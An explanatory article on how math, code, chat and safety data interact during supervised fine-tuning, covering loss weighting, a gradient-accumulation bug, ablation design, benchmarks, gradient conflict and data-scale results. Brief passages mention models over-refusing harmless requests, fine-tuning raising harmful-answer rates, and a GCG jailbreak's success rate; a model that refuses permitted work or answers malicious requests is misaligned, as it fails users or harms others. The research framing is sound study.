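# How math, code, chat and safety data help or hurt one another in supervised fine-tuning

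## What a mixed fine-tuning run is and how interference is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training in which a language model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. It follows pretraining, the far longer stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, and SFT is usually the first step toward making it do so. Developers draw the examples from many datasets, which may contain worked solutions to math problems, short programs, conversations with real users or refusals of dangerous requests. The combined set, including each dataset's share of it, is called the mixture. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a fully published recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports an SFT mixture of 939,344 prompts, of which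 about 36% are math, 15% code, 12% safety and 12% general chat.

Each skill in a mixture, such as math, code, chat or safety, has its own training data and tests. Data for all the skills trains the same parameters, so data for one skill can change the scores on another. Researchers call a drop in the other skill's scores interference, or negative transfer, and a rise positive transfer. Many of the reported effects are only a point or two, and a difference that small can easily come from the way the training code averages the loss, a comparison model that trained for longer, or chance.

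### The loss on a single answer

Training software first cuts the prompt and the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the answer the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the part of the answer before that point. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. It is 0.69 when that probability was one half, and 4.6 when it was one in a hundred. The standard SFT loss, as *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sets it out, is the average over all the tokens that count:

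$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t^*$ the correct token at position $t$, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities the model computes, and $N$ the number of tokens. Each training step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the formula's value. This only moves the model toward the wording of the given answer, since the formula doesn't include any check of whether a proof holds or a program runs.

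Supervised fine-tuning normally averages the loss over the response tokens in a batch and masks out the prompt and the padding (filler that brings short examples up to a common length), according to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026). *ADAPT* (2025), a study of task mixtures for models of about one billion parameters, instead computes the loss over the instruction and response together, which gives datasets with long prompts more weight than they would have under the usual practice.

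### A share of the examples is not a share of the loss

For a mixture, the total loss is a weighted sum with one term per skill:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\, L_k(\theta), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

$L_k$ is the average loss on the data of skill $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that skill. Few developers set the weights directly. They decide how many examples of each skill to include, and the weights then depend on how the software averages. If every token counts equally, a skill with $n_k$ examples of mean answer length $\ell_k$ has the weight

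$$w_k = \frac{n_k \ell_k}{\sum_j n_j \ell_j}$$

If the software averages within each example and then across examples, every example counts equally and the weight is $n_k / \sum_j n_j$.

Token weighting and example weighting can give the same data very different shares of the weight in the loss. Suppose a mixture has 100 examples, of which 10 are refusals of 50 tokens each and 90 are other answers of 500 tokens each. The refusals get 10% of the weight under example weighting but only about 1.1% under token weighting, because they contribute 500 of the 45,500 tokens. To give them 10% under token weighting, a developer would have to make refusals more than half of all examples. A safety dataset whose answers include long explanations would lose less weight. The loss each skill contributes also depends on how well the model already predicts its tokens, and stock refusal phrases soon become easy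 to predict.

This problem arises in practice when a model combines tasks of very different length. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from an Alibaba team that builds models for reading documents, describes a mixture in which reconstructing a full page takes thousands of tokens and extracting one field takes only a few. Balancing the number of examples did not balance the supervision, so the team trained one branch of the model with token weighting and another with example weighting, then merged the two. *MusTBench* (2026), a study of language models for music, sets the weights by hand. It averages the loss within each answer, then within each question type, and gives every type present in a small batch the same total weight.

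How closely a dataset's nominal share matches its share of the training tokens depends on how the developer samples the data. *TrajLong* (2026) gives a dataset's expected token share as its sampling weight times its mean length, divided by the sum of that product over all datasets. In that study, the sampling weights apply to long packed sequences, each filled with several conversations, and the difference is small. One dataset with 37.83% of the sampling weight has 40.01% of the tokens. Masking can also change the shares, even when the developer defines the mixture in tokens, because masked tokens don't enter the loss. In the pretraining experiments of *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), math made up only 43.58% of the loss tokens in a nominal one-to-one mixture of math and other data. The most direct solution is to define the mixture in loss tokens, as *K2-V2* (2025) does for an SFT set of roughly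 10 million documents and 10 billion loss tokens. Many descriptions of mixtures give only example counts, and a reader cannot calculate the weights from those without the answer lengths and the averaging rule.

### The averaging fault that the Tülu 3 team found

Sometimes developers do not know the averaging rule their code uses. Early in the work on Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues noticed that models trained with their own code scored worse than models from other setups, such as one that ran on Google's TPU chips. They traced most of the gap to how Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library handled gradient accumulation.

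Gradient accumulation is a way to save memory. A large batch may not fit on a graphics processor, so the software splits it into mini-batches, computes the gradient (the direction of change for the parameters) on each, adds the results and updates the model once. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the case of mini-batches of 8 examples over 4 rounds, which should equal a batch of 32. For two answers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and summed losses $l_1$ and $l_2$, Lambert and colleagues show where the equality broke. With both answers in one pass, the library computed

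$$L = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and with one answer per pass it computed

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

The upper formula counts every token equally, and the lower one counts every example equally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book that discusses the same choice for another training method, gives an example with two answers, one of 5 tokens with a summed loss of 14 and one of 10 tokens with a summed loss of 19. The combined loss is 2.2 by the upper formula and 2.35 by the lower. The two values are close, but the lower formula gives each token of the short answer twice the weight of each token of the long one.

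So a setting that engineers adjust to fit their hardware also changed the mixture without warning. In the refusal example, averaging over the whole batch gives the safety data about 1.1% of the loss. If the software draws examples at random and averages over mini-batches, the expected share is about 1.5% with mini-batches of four, 2.6% with two and the full 10% with one. Two teams could train on the same files, publish the same table of datasets and still differ ninefold in the weight of their safety data.

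Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (October 2024) acknowledged the fault and gave the correct rule, which is to sum the loss over all mini-batches in a step and then divide once by the total number of non-padding tokens. Lambert and colleagues instead dropped the denominator and trained on the summed loss, which also counts all tokens equally. This changes the scale of the loss, so it needs a new learning rate (the size of each training step). They tried a range of rates with both kinds of loss and found that the summed loss with a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ worked best. Comparisons that don't retune the learning rate are hard to interpret because, as *PriFT* (2026) points out, a different weighting rule can change the average loss and therefore the effective learning rate. Later work that uses the Tülu training code, including *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of open post-training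 datasets, inherits the summed loss as a default.

In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how the weighting affects scores. They deliberately averaged over tokens within groups of examples and then over the groups, as the faulty code did. When they cut the groups from 32 examples to 4, keeping the total at 256, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, fell by 7 points and the median length of its answers fell from 941 to 865. Weighting by example favors short answers and makes the model briefer, and the judges in such tests tend to prefer longer answers. Limozin and colleagues found the same fault still present in 2026 in two popular training programs, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Fixing it in OpenRLHF raised the average score on six tests from 48.3 to 49.1, about one standard deviation between runs. But they trained only on math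 solutions, so their results don't show how the fault affects the balance between skills.

### Three comparisons and what each one confounds

Interference means that the other data caused a lower score than the model would have reached without it. Researchers can't observe both cases in one model, so they train a second model for comparison. What the difference in scores means depends on which comparison model they choose.

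One way to measure interference is to compare the mixed model with a specialist, a model trained on data for a single skill. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters fine-tuned on math, code and chat data separately with models fine-tuned on all three together, using the full datasets and fractions down to 1/256. At each fraction, the mixed model had as much math data as the math specialist. This keeps the skill's own data constant, but the mixed run also includes the other two datasets and therefore takes more training steps. Lambert and colleagues instead used specialists to estimate an approximate upper bound for the general model. For each skill, they searched for the datasets that gave the best score, ignoring every other test. The gap between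 the general model and this bound reflects both interference and any later reduction or replacement of the specialist's data.

The specialist also has to be well trained. Limozin and colleagues describe a separate bug, in the DeepSpeed training library, that discarded all but the first mini-batch of each step. Fixing it alone raised the SFT average from 48.3 to 53.4, and several published methods had reported gains over baselines affected by it. Poorly chosen training settings lowered another baseline by 5.5 points. Errors of this size would outweigh most reported interference, and if they affect only the specialist, the mixture looks harmless.

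A removal ablation takes one dataset out of the full mixture and trains again on the rest. It tests whether the dataset is worth including, which is usually what a developer wants to know. But it also makes the mixture smaller. Math makes up 334,252 of the Tülu 3 prompts. At the recipe's two passes over the data and batches of 128, a run without them would have about 9,450 steps instead of 14,700, so a change in chat scores could come from the missing math or the shorter training. This is less of a problem when removing the safety data, which makes up only 12% of the prompts. Another difficulty is that one dataset can teach several skills. Dong and colleagues note that ShareGPT, their chat dataset, contains some code, so a mixture without its code dataset still teaches some code. And if two datasets can substitute for each other, removing either one alone may show no effect.

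An addition ablation keeps a base mixture fixed and adds one dataset. For example, Dong and colleagues kept all the chat data and added growing fractions of the math and code data. Because the base skills keep all their examples, a fall in their scores is better evidence of interference than it would be if the new data replaced some of those examples. But adding data also makes training longer. The model may lose some chat ability just from taking more steps, or gain some because the base mixture had not trained it enough. A control run that takes the same number of extra steps on more of the base data would separate these effects from those of the added data.

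A fixed budget, meaning a set total of examples or tokens, keeps training runs the same length. *ADAPT*, for instance, holds the total constant and changes only how it is divided among tasks. But under a fixed budget, every added example displaces another. If 90,000 examples are split evenly among math, code and chat, each skill has 30,000. If safety data take a third of the budget, each of the three falls to 20,000, and a lower math score may be due only to the model having a third less math to learn from. The combined effect of adding safety data and removing other data matters to someone deciding how best to use a limited amount of computing, but it can mislead about whether safety data themselves damage math. A study that reports only fixed-budget results cannot settle that question.

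### The tests

The studies of mixtures draw on a fairly small stock of tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school math word problems | Share of correct final answers |
| MATH | Solve competition problems in algebra, calculus and other fields | Share of correct final answers |
| HumanEval | Complete a Python function from its description | Share of problems whose code passes the tests |
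| MT-Bench | Hold short two-turn conversations on mixed topics | Grade from 1 to 10 by a strong language model |
| AlpacaEval | Answer prompts typical of real users | Share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model |
| IFEval | Obey constraints that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" | Share of prompts with all constraints met |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects | Share of correct choices |
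| Safety suites | Refuse harmful requests and, in some suites, answer harmless ones | Share of correct refusals and answers |

Scoring rules can create apparent interference. On MATH, Lambert and colleagues found that models often ignored the required answer format, and that extracting answers more tolerantly sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. Chat data that change how a model lays out its solutions could therefore lower a strictly scored math result without making the model worse at math. Lambert and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, while Muennighoff and colleagues used the older version, which does not. Lambert and colleagues also count a HumanEval problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so their code scores are not comparable with those of studies that allow only one attempt.

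Safety averages need the most care because a data mixture can raise them by making the model refuse more, even if that makes it less useful. The Tülu 3 safety average is the unweighted mean of six suites. Only two of them, XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, explicitly check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score 44% on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, and 100% on HarmBench, whose 321 prompts are all harmful.

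### Test size and seed variation

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. AIME 2024, a pair of mathematics competition papers now commonly used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, each worth less than 0.1 points. A smaller test also measures the underlying ability less precisely. If the problems are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 50% on HumanEval has a standard error of about 4 points, and a score of 76% on GSM8K has one of about 1.2. The difference between two models' scores on the same test is usually more precise than these figures suggest, because both models face the same easy and hard problems, but a difference of two or three problems is still too small to conclude much from. Limozin and colleagues average 32 attempts at each AIME problem, which reduces the effect of luck within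 a problem but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

Scores also vary between runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training. Lambert and colleagues saw enough of this variation to recommend multiple runs. In the three corrected SFT runs of Limozin and colleagues, the average over six math tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but the figure was 1.4 on AIME 2024 alone and 2.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Averages are steadier because the ups and downs of single tests partly cancel, but claims about interference concern single skills, so they rest on the noisier scores. If two single runs each have a standard deviation of 2.9, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 points between them. Many ablations nevertheless use one run per mixture because each run is expensive,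 and in such a study a two-point fall on HumanEval is a difference of about three problems.

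## How training on one skill changes another

A model trained on mixed data can score lower on a skill for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. Training on another skill may push the parameters in a direction that raises the first skill's loss (opposed gradients). It may use up some of a limited number of examples or steps (displaced budget). It may teach a way of answering that the model then uses on tasks it doesn't suit (carried-over answer style). Or it may move the parameters so far from their earlier values that the model loses abilities it already had (drift). Several of these can happen in the same run, so each needs its own control experiment.

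### Opposed gradients

The gradient of a skill's loss, $g_i = \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$, has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on skill $i$ subtracts a small multiple of it, so the new parameters are $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A first-order expansion gives the loss of another skill $j$ after that step:

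$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

A small training step on skill $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss of skill $j$ by about $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two skills' gradients. The step lowers skill $j$'s loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. When two gradients have equal length, a cosine of 0.1 means that a math step lowers the code loss by a tenth as much as a code step would.

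For example, a model with two parameters might have a math gradient $g_{\text{math}} = (1, 0)$ and a chat gradient $g_{\text{chat}} = (-0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is −0.5, so the skills conflict. Training on an equal mixture uses the average of the two gradients, $(0.25, 0.5)$.

| Training step | Change in math loss | Change in chat loss |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Chat only | +0.05 | −0.125 |
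| Equal mixture | −0.025 | −0.0375 |
| Equal mixture after projection | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The equal mixture achieves only a quarter of the math-only gain. Half of the gain is lost because the math gradient has half the weight, so it would lower the math loss by only 0.05 even without any conflict. The chat half of the step then raises the math loss by 0.025, which removes another quarter of the gain. Both losses still fall, so opposed gradients can slow a skill's improvement without making the model worse at it than before. A comparison with a specialist would still count the difference as interference.

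This account comes from multi-task learning, the study of models that learn several tasks at once. Yu and colleagues gave it its best-known form in 2020 with a method called PCGrad. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, describe how it works. PCGrad computes a separate gradient for each task and checks whether the dot product of any two is negative. If it is, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

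$$g_i^{\text{proj}} = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

In the example, projection changes the math gradient to $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the chat gradient to $(0, 1)$. Their average gives the last row of the table, where both losses fall further than under the plain mixture, but the step is 44% longer. At equal length, the projected step would lower the math loss by about 0.028 and the chat loss by about 0.035, so compared with the plain mixture it would only shift a little of the gain from chat to math.

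If opposed gradients cause the interference, a skill should get worse even when all its own data is kept, and the size of the drop should depend on what the other data contains. The natural control is to project out the conflicting part of each step while keeping the data and step length the same. Any interference that remains must have another cause.

The first-order rule is reliable only for one small step of plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, and a run takes thousands of steps, during which the gradients change. The dot product is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent a pair of tasks in which one helps the other but is hurt by it. *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) reports such pairs among instruction tasks, where training on one task raised accuracy on the other, but training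 on the other lowered accuracy on the first.

### Gradient measurements in large models

Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no study that measured gradient similarity among math, code, chat and safety data together during supervised fine-tuning of a large model. Partial measurements exist, but they differ on how strongly these types of data conflict.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared a safety gradient with gradients from math and code data in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refuses most harmful requests. They describe the similarity between the safety gradient and the others as mostly negative, but they also write that it oscillates around zero and show it only as a plotted curve, so the average conflict may be small. Their code data consist only of database queries.

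Zhang and colleagues then tried something close to the projection control. Whenever a task gradient conflicted with the safety gradient, they removed the main safety directions from the task gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning on grade-school math raised the share of malicious requests that Llama answered harmfully from 1.5% to 7.6%. With the projection, the share was 0%, and math accuracy was 84.7% instead of 84.9%. The small loss of accuracy fits their finding that safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for math and 35% for code.

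However, the projection also made the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 23.6% of the malicious requests harmfully before fine-tuning and only 1.8% after math training with the projection. This is likely because the method corrects training steps that would weaken safety but applies in full those that would strengthen it. So the experiment supports the idea that opposed gradients cause some of the safety loss, but it cannot show how much.

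In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on math, science, logic and code. Using 200 examples per task, they found gradient cosines of around 0.1 between tasks, but the total weight changes from the math and code runs pointed in opposing directions. They treat any overlap between tasks as interference, although by the first-order rule a positive overlap should help. They also prove that the dot product in SFT is at most the product of the two tasks' typical gradient lengths, which limits how strong an effect can be but doesn't determine whether it helps or hurts.

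The paper's scores suggest that the overlap did little harm when the tasks were mixed. In a second experiment, which updated all the parameters of the same model, mixed SFT came within 1.4 points of single-task SFT on all six tests and scored slightly higher on logic and code.

Cai and colleagues found that math and chat gradients often conflicted when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a reward determines which of them to reinforce. Those gradients may differ considerably from gradients computed on fixed example answers. Cai and colleagues applied PCGrad separately to each module of the network because the degree of conflict varied between modules. The average chat score rose from 23.4 to 32.8, while the math average fell slightly from 34.1 to 33.5. Both should have risen if conflict had been holding both skills back.

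An average over a whole skill can also hide conflict in a minority of its examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) ranks individual examples in the Tülu 3 mixture by how closely their gradients align with those of unsafe responses, then removes the top 20% to create a dataset called SafeTulu. Training on SafeTulu reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated attack on safety training, by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and their capabilities largely held up or improved. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic told as a story, which contain nothing a content filter would flag. Removing a fifth of the data also shortens training, which could explain part of the gain. But selecting examples by gradient worked better than filtering with a judge model, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered.

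### Displaced budget

A skill can improve less in a mixture even when its gradient is unrelated to all the others, because other data displaces some of its own. If the math and chat gradients in the example were perpendicular, an equal mixture would still make only half as much progress on math as training on math alone. Under displacement, the harm to a skill should depend on how much of its own data the developer gave up and how much the model was still learning from that data, regardless of what replaced it. A skill that has stopped improving with more data should lose very little.

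The control is a specialist trained on the same reduced amount of data for the same number of passes. Any remaining gap must come from one of the other causes. Siboni and Rostami avoid part of the problem by leaving the task they test out of their mixtures, each of which has 6,000 examples. Accuracy on that task still varied with the choice of the other tasks, which a loss of its own examples cannot explain.

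Tasks with equal numbers of examples, or even of tokens, can still influence a training step unequally, because some produce much larger gradients than others. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports that code had the largest gradients in a multi-domain reinforcement learning run but some of the smallest gains in reward. In a run on math tasks alone, the squared gradient norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. A task can therefore account for much of a shared update while improving little. Whether the imbalance is as large in SFT remains to be tested.

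The effects of budget and conflict fit into one formula. If skill $j$ has share $p_j$ of the mixture, the combined gradient is $\sum_j p_j g_j$, and one step changes the loss of skill $i$ by $-\sum_j \eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)\, p_j$. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, use a law of the same form to describe data mixing:

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - \sum_j A_{ij}^t\, p_j^t$$

Here $t$ numbers the rounds of training, and the entry $A_{ij}$ gives the effect of task $j$'s share on task $i$'s loss. In the two-parameter example, the matrix is

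$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.05 \\ -0.05 & 0.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

and shares of one half each give the same falls of 0.025 and 0.0375 as before. The numbers on the diagonal describe what a task gains from its own data, and the others describe what it gains or loses from the other task. Because the shares must sum to one, giving more to one task always takes something from another.

Chen and colleagues tested the linear law on nine instruction tasks with Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. They trained on each of ten mixtures for 500 steps and then tried 50 different mixtures for the next 100 steps. On average, the law explained only 42% of the variation in loss, compared with about 95% in their main pretraining experiments. It fit tasks with open-ended answers much better (73%) than those with a fixed set of choices (17%), and explained just 9% for MathQA, a multiple-choice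 math task. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned the fixed-choice tasks so early that more data no longer lowered their loss consistently.

A static version of the law did better, explaining 89% of the variation. It relates one fixed mixture to the loss at the end of a run, using an exponential instead of a straight line. The shares were therefore a fairly good guide to the final loss, even though their effect over a short stretch of training was hard to predict. Neither version can describe every case. For example, with one pair of pretraining sources, books and web pages, the loss on books began to rise once books took up too much of the mixture.

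Gradients have not been a reliable way to set the matrix's entries. An earlier method, DoGE, sets each entry to the dot product of two gradients, much as the derivation suggests. In Chen and colleagues' pretraining tests, DoGE beat an equal mixture on only one of six datasets. Their nine instruction tasks included no code, safety or open conversation, and developers now fine-tune models many times larger than Pythia-160M.

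### Carried-over answer style

A model learns a way of answering from every dataset, along with the content. Math solutions may end in a fixed phrase, code answers may come without explanation, and refusals are often a single sentence. The model can then carry the style of one skill's data over to another skill. For example, short refusals in the safety data can lead it to cut its reasoning short on other tasks.

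Datasets with conflicting styles can produce opposed gradients even if neither contains errors. Suppose one dataset answers requests for a function with bare code, another starts with an explanation, and the model gives each opening a probability of one half. The gradient with respect to the model's raw scores for the two openings is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ from the first dataset and $(0.5, -0.5)$ from the second. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the datasets and they are equally large, the model minimizes its loss by keeping both openings at one half. The loss on that token then stays at 0.69 however long training continues.

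Interference caused by answer style should show up mainly on tests that are strict about format or length, and it should shrink when the prompt specifies the format or the grader accepts more than one. The cleanest control would be to rewrite the answers in all datasets into one style without changing their content or number. If the interference disappeared, style would be the likely cause.

Dong and colleagues examined how their LLaMA-13B model represents math, code and chat queries. They took 100 queries from each dataset, recorded the activations at the 15th layer, a middle layer, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method for drawing data with thousands of dimensions in two dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. The math queries stood somewhat apart, while the code and chat queries partly overlapped. Dong and colleagues suggest that math and chat rarely conflict because they are so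 different, and that code and chat interfere because they are similar but follow different formats.

The plot is weak evidence for that explanation. t-SNE does not preserve the distances between groups, so two groups that overlap in the plot may be well separated in the full space. The plot can also change with the settings and the random start. Dong and colleagues plotted only the queries, although SFT computes its loss on the answers. Math problems may stand apart because of their numbers and stock wording. The main problem is that overlap does not show whether two kinds of data help or hurt each other. Similar questions could just as well help each other, and Siboni and Rostami found that choosing training tasks by their similarity to the target worked worse than choosing them by measured effect, by 3 to 16 points on two of their reasoning tasks.

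In a more useful test, Dong and colleagues used automatic topic tags to remove the code and math conversations from ShareGPT, their chat dataset. With the full amount of data, this eased the conflict between skills somewhat. They attribute the improvement to differences between ShareGPT's code and math answers and those in the specialized datasets, which fits the style account. But the filtering also cut the chat data from 86,000 examples to 63,000, which reduced the total amount of training. Rewriting the 23,000 removed conversations in the format of the specialized data would have tested style without changing the amount of data.

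### Drift away from earlier weights

Fine-tuning can damage a skill even when its gradient is zero. Suppose earlier training has brought the model to a minimum of the loss for skill $j$. The first-order rule then predicts no change from a small step in any direction. For a larger move $\Delta$, the next term of the expansion takes over:

$$L_j(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_j(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H_j\, \Delta$$

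The matrix $H_j$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction does about four times the damage. From a minimum, moving in any direction along which the loss curves increases the loss, so new data can harm the old skill without opposing it.

If drift causes the damage, the damage should grow with the learning rate and the number of steps, and it should fall mainly on skills with no data in the mixture, as can happen to general abilities after math-only training. Two ways to limit the damage are to keep the weights near their starting point, for example by penalizing their distance from it, and to use replay, which adds a little of the earlier data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes both methods theoretically for safety and shows that added safety data protect better the more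 closely they resemble the original safety training data. Limiting the distance requires no such data, but it may also stop the model from learning the new task.

SFT moves a model's parameters much further than reinforcement learning does. Zhu and colleagues measured an average update length of 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for reinforcement learning. SFT changed 93% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, compared with about 20% for reinforcement learning. SFT also did more damage to tasks the model had not been trained on. But the SFT updates for different tasks also overlapped more, so the extra damage could be due to the size of the updates, their direction, or both.

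In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary math runs with Llama, the share of malicious requests answered harmfully rose with longer training, from 7.6% after five passes over the data to 9.4% after ten and 14.5% after twenty. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would a small conflict repeated at every step. Their projection helps distinguish the two explanations. It removes only about ten directions from weight matrices that have thousands, so the weights should still move nearly as far, yet the model kept its safety behavior and learned the math almost as well. At least for safety after math training, the direction of the updates seems to matter more than their total length.

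## How the amount of data decides whether skills help or hurt each other

Dong and colleagues (2023, published at ACL 2024) studied fine-tuning on math, code and chat data. They concluded that adding data for other skills helps a model trained on few examples of each skill and hurts one trained on many. Their scores support this fairly well for math, but most of the differences for code amount to only a handful of test problems.

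Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 33B) as both specialists and mixed models. The math dataset, GSM8K RFT, has 110,142 worked solutions to only about 7,500 grade-school problems. Code Alpaca has 20,022 programming instructions with answers, and ShareGPT has 86,060 exchanges between users and ChatGPT or other chatbots. They trained on the full datasets and on random samples of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of each. The smallest samples contain 430 math solutions, 78 code answers and 336 chats. Every run made three passes over its data.

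### What each skill gains from its own data

Math accuracy improved with every increase in data at all three model sizes. The 7B model solved 12.7% of the GSM8K test after training on 430 solutions and 49.1% after training on the full set. The 33B model made most of its progress with little data, reaching 54.6% with 1/16 of the set and 57.9% with all of it. The larger samples mostly add more solutions to problems the model has already seen, and new problems might have kept accuracy rising for longer.

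Chat performance leveled off much sooner. On MT-Bench, the 7B model scored 4.00 with 336 chats, 5.11 with 1,344 and 5.88 with all 86,060. The 33B model jumped from 2.30 with 336 chats to 5.99 with 1,344, then gained only 0.64 more with the full set. Dong and colleagues conclude that about a thousand examples are enough for general conversational ability to emerge, and that it improves slowly from there.

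The code results were less regular. The 7B model solved 20 of the 164 HumanEval problems with 1/16 of Code Alpaca, 19 with a quarter of it and 30 with the whole dataset. The 13B model went from 17 problems to 22 between the smallest sample and a quarter of the data, then improved more with the full dataset. Only the 33B model improved steadily, from 23 problems to 44. Dong and colleagues suggest that Code Alpaca and HumanEval contain different kinds of problems, and that larger models are better at carrying over what the two have in common. Chance could also explain much of the unevenness in a test this small.

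HumanEval is also a poor measure of what a model learned from Code Alpaca. The 13B model trained only on chat solved 27 problems, while the 13B code specialist solved 28 according to the paper's main table. Much of the ability to solve these problems must therefore come from pretraining or from the code in ShareGPT.

### Where the gain from mixing turns into a loss

The next table compares the mixed model with the specialist for each skill. Both trained on the same amount of data for that skill, but the mixed model also trained on equal shares of the other two datasets. A plus sign means mixing helped. The HumanEval rows give the difference in the number of problems solved. Two cells have two values because the paper reports two different results for them.

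| Test and model | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B (points) | +2.1 | +3.1 | −2.9 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| GSM8K, 13B | +6.5 | +5.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 or −0.9 |
| GSM8K, 33B | +7.3 | +2.1 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval, 7B (problems) | +10 | +9 | −5 | −4 | −6 |
| HumanEval, 13B | +3 | +9 | +3 | +1 | +4 or −2 |
| HumanEval, 33B | +6 | 0 | +8 | −5 | −13 |
| MT-Bench, 7B (grade) | +0.11 | +0.16 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
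| MT-Bench, 13B | +1.45 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| MT-Bench, 33B | +2.28 | −0.26 | +0.09 | −0.74 | −0.56 |

For the 7B model, all three skills switch from gain to loss between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. Math switches between 1,720 and 6,883 solutions at every model size. Most of the math losses are individually small enough to be chance, but all nine comparisons at the larger amounts are negative and all six at the smaller amounts are positive. The pattern is less clear for code and chat in the larger models.

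Once mixing starts to hurt math scores, the drop doesn't grow with more data. At 7B, it is 2.9 points with 1/16 of the data and 1.6 with all of it. If each additional example from another dataset did a little more damage, the drop should have grown. It seems more likely that mixing brings an early benefit that runs out and does a small, fairly constant amount of harm.

The early benefit could come partly from longer training. The mixed run has almost eleven times as many examples as the code run at every fraction, so it takes roughly eleven times as many steps. The paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 128 in another. At 128, the code specialist with 78 examples would have updated its parameters only two or three times, compared with about 20 times for the mixed model. Such a short run may barely teach a pretrained model to answer in the chat format that all the tests use. Dong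 and colleagues suspect that the smallest code sample disrupted the 7B model's existing ability, since the model solved only 9 HumanEval problems after that run. The 7B chat specialist, which had no Code Alpaca data, solved 17.

Dong and colleagues attribute the benefit to the greater diversity of the mixed data. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them because no specialist trained for as many steps as the mixed model. Training each specialist on repeated passes over its small dataset until the steps matched could test this, although the extra passes might cause overfitting.

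The 7B model showed the same reversal when trained on other tasks: factual questions, finding names in text, and translation between English and German. These datasets have only a few thousand examples each. On the factual questions, mixing raised the F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, from 13.6 to 21.4 with an eighth of the data. Mixing still helped with half the data, but with the full set it lowered the score from 33.5 to 32.1. The amount of data at which mixing stops helping therefore depends on the task.

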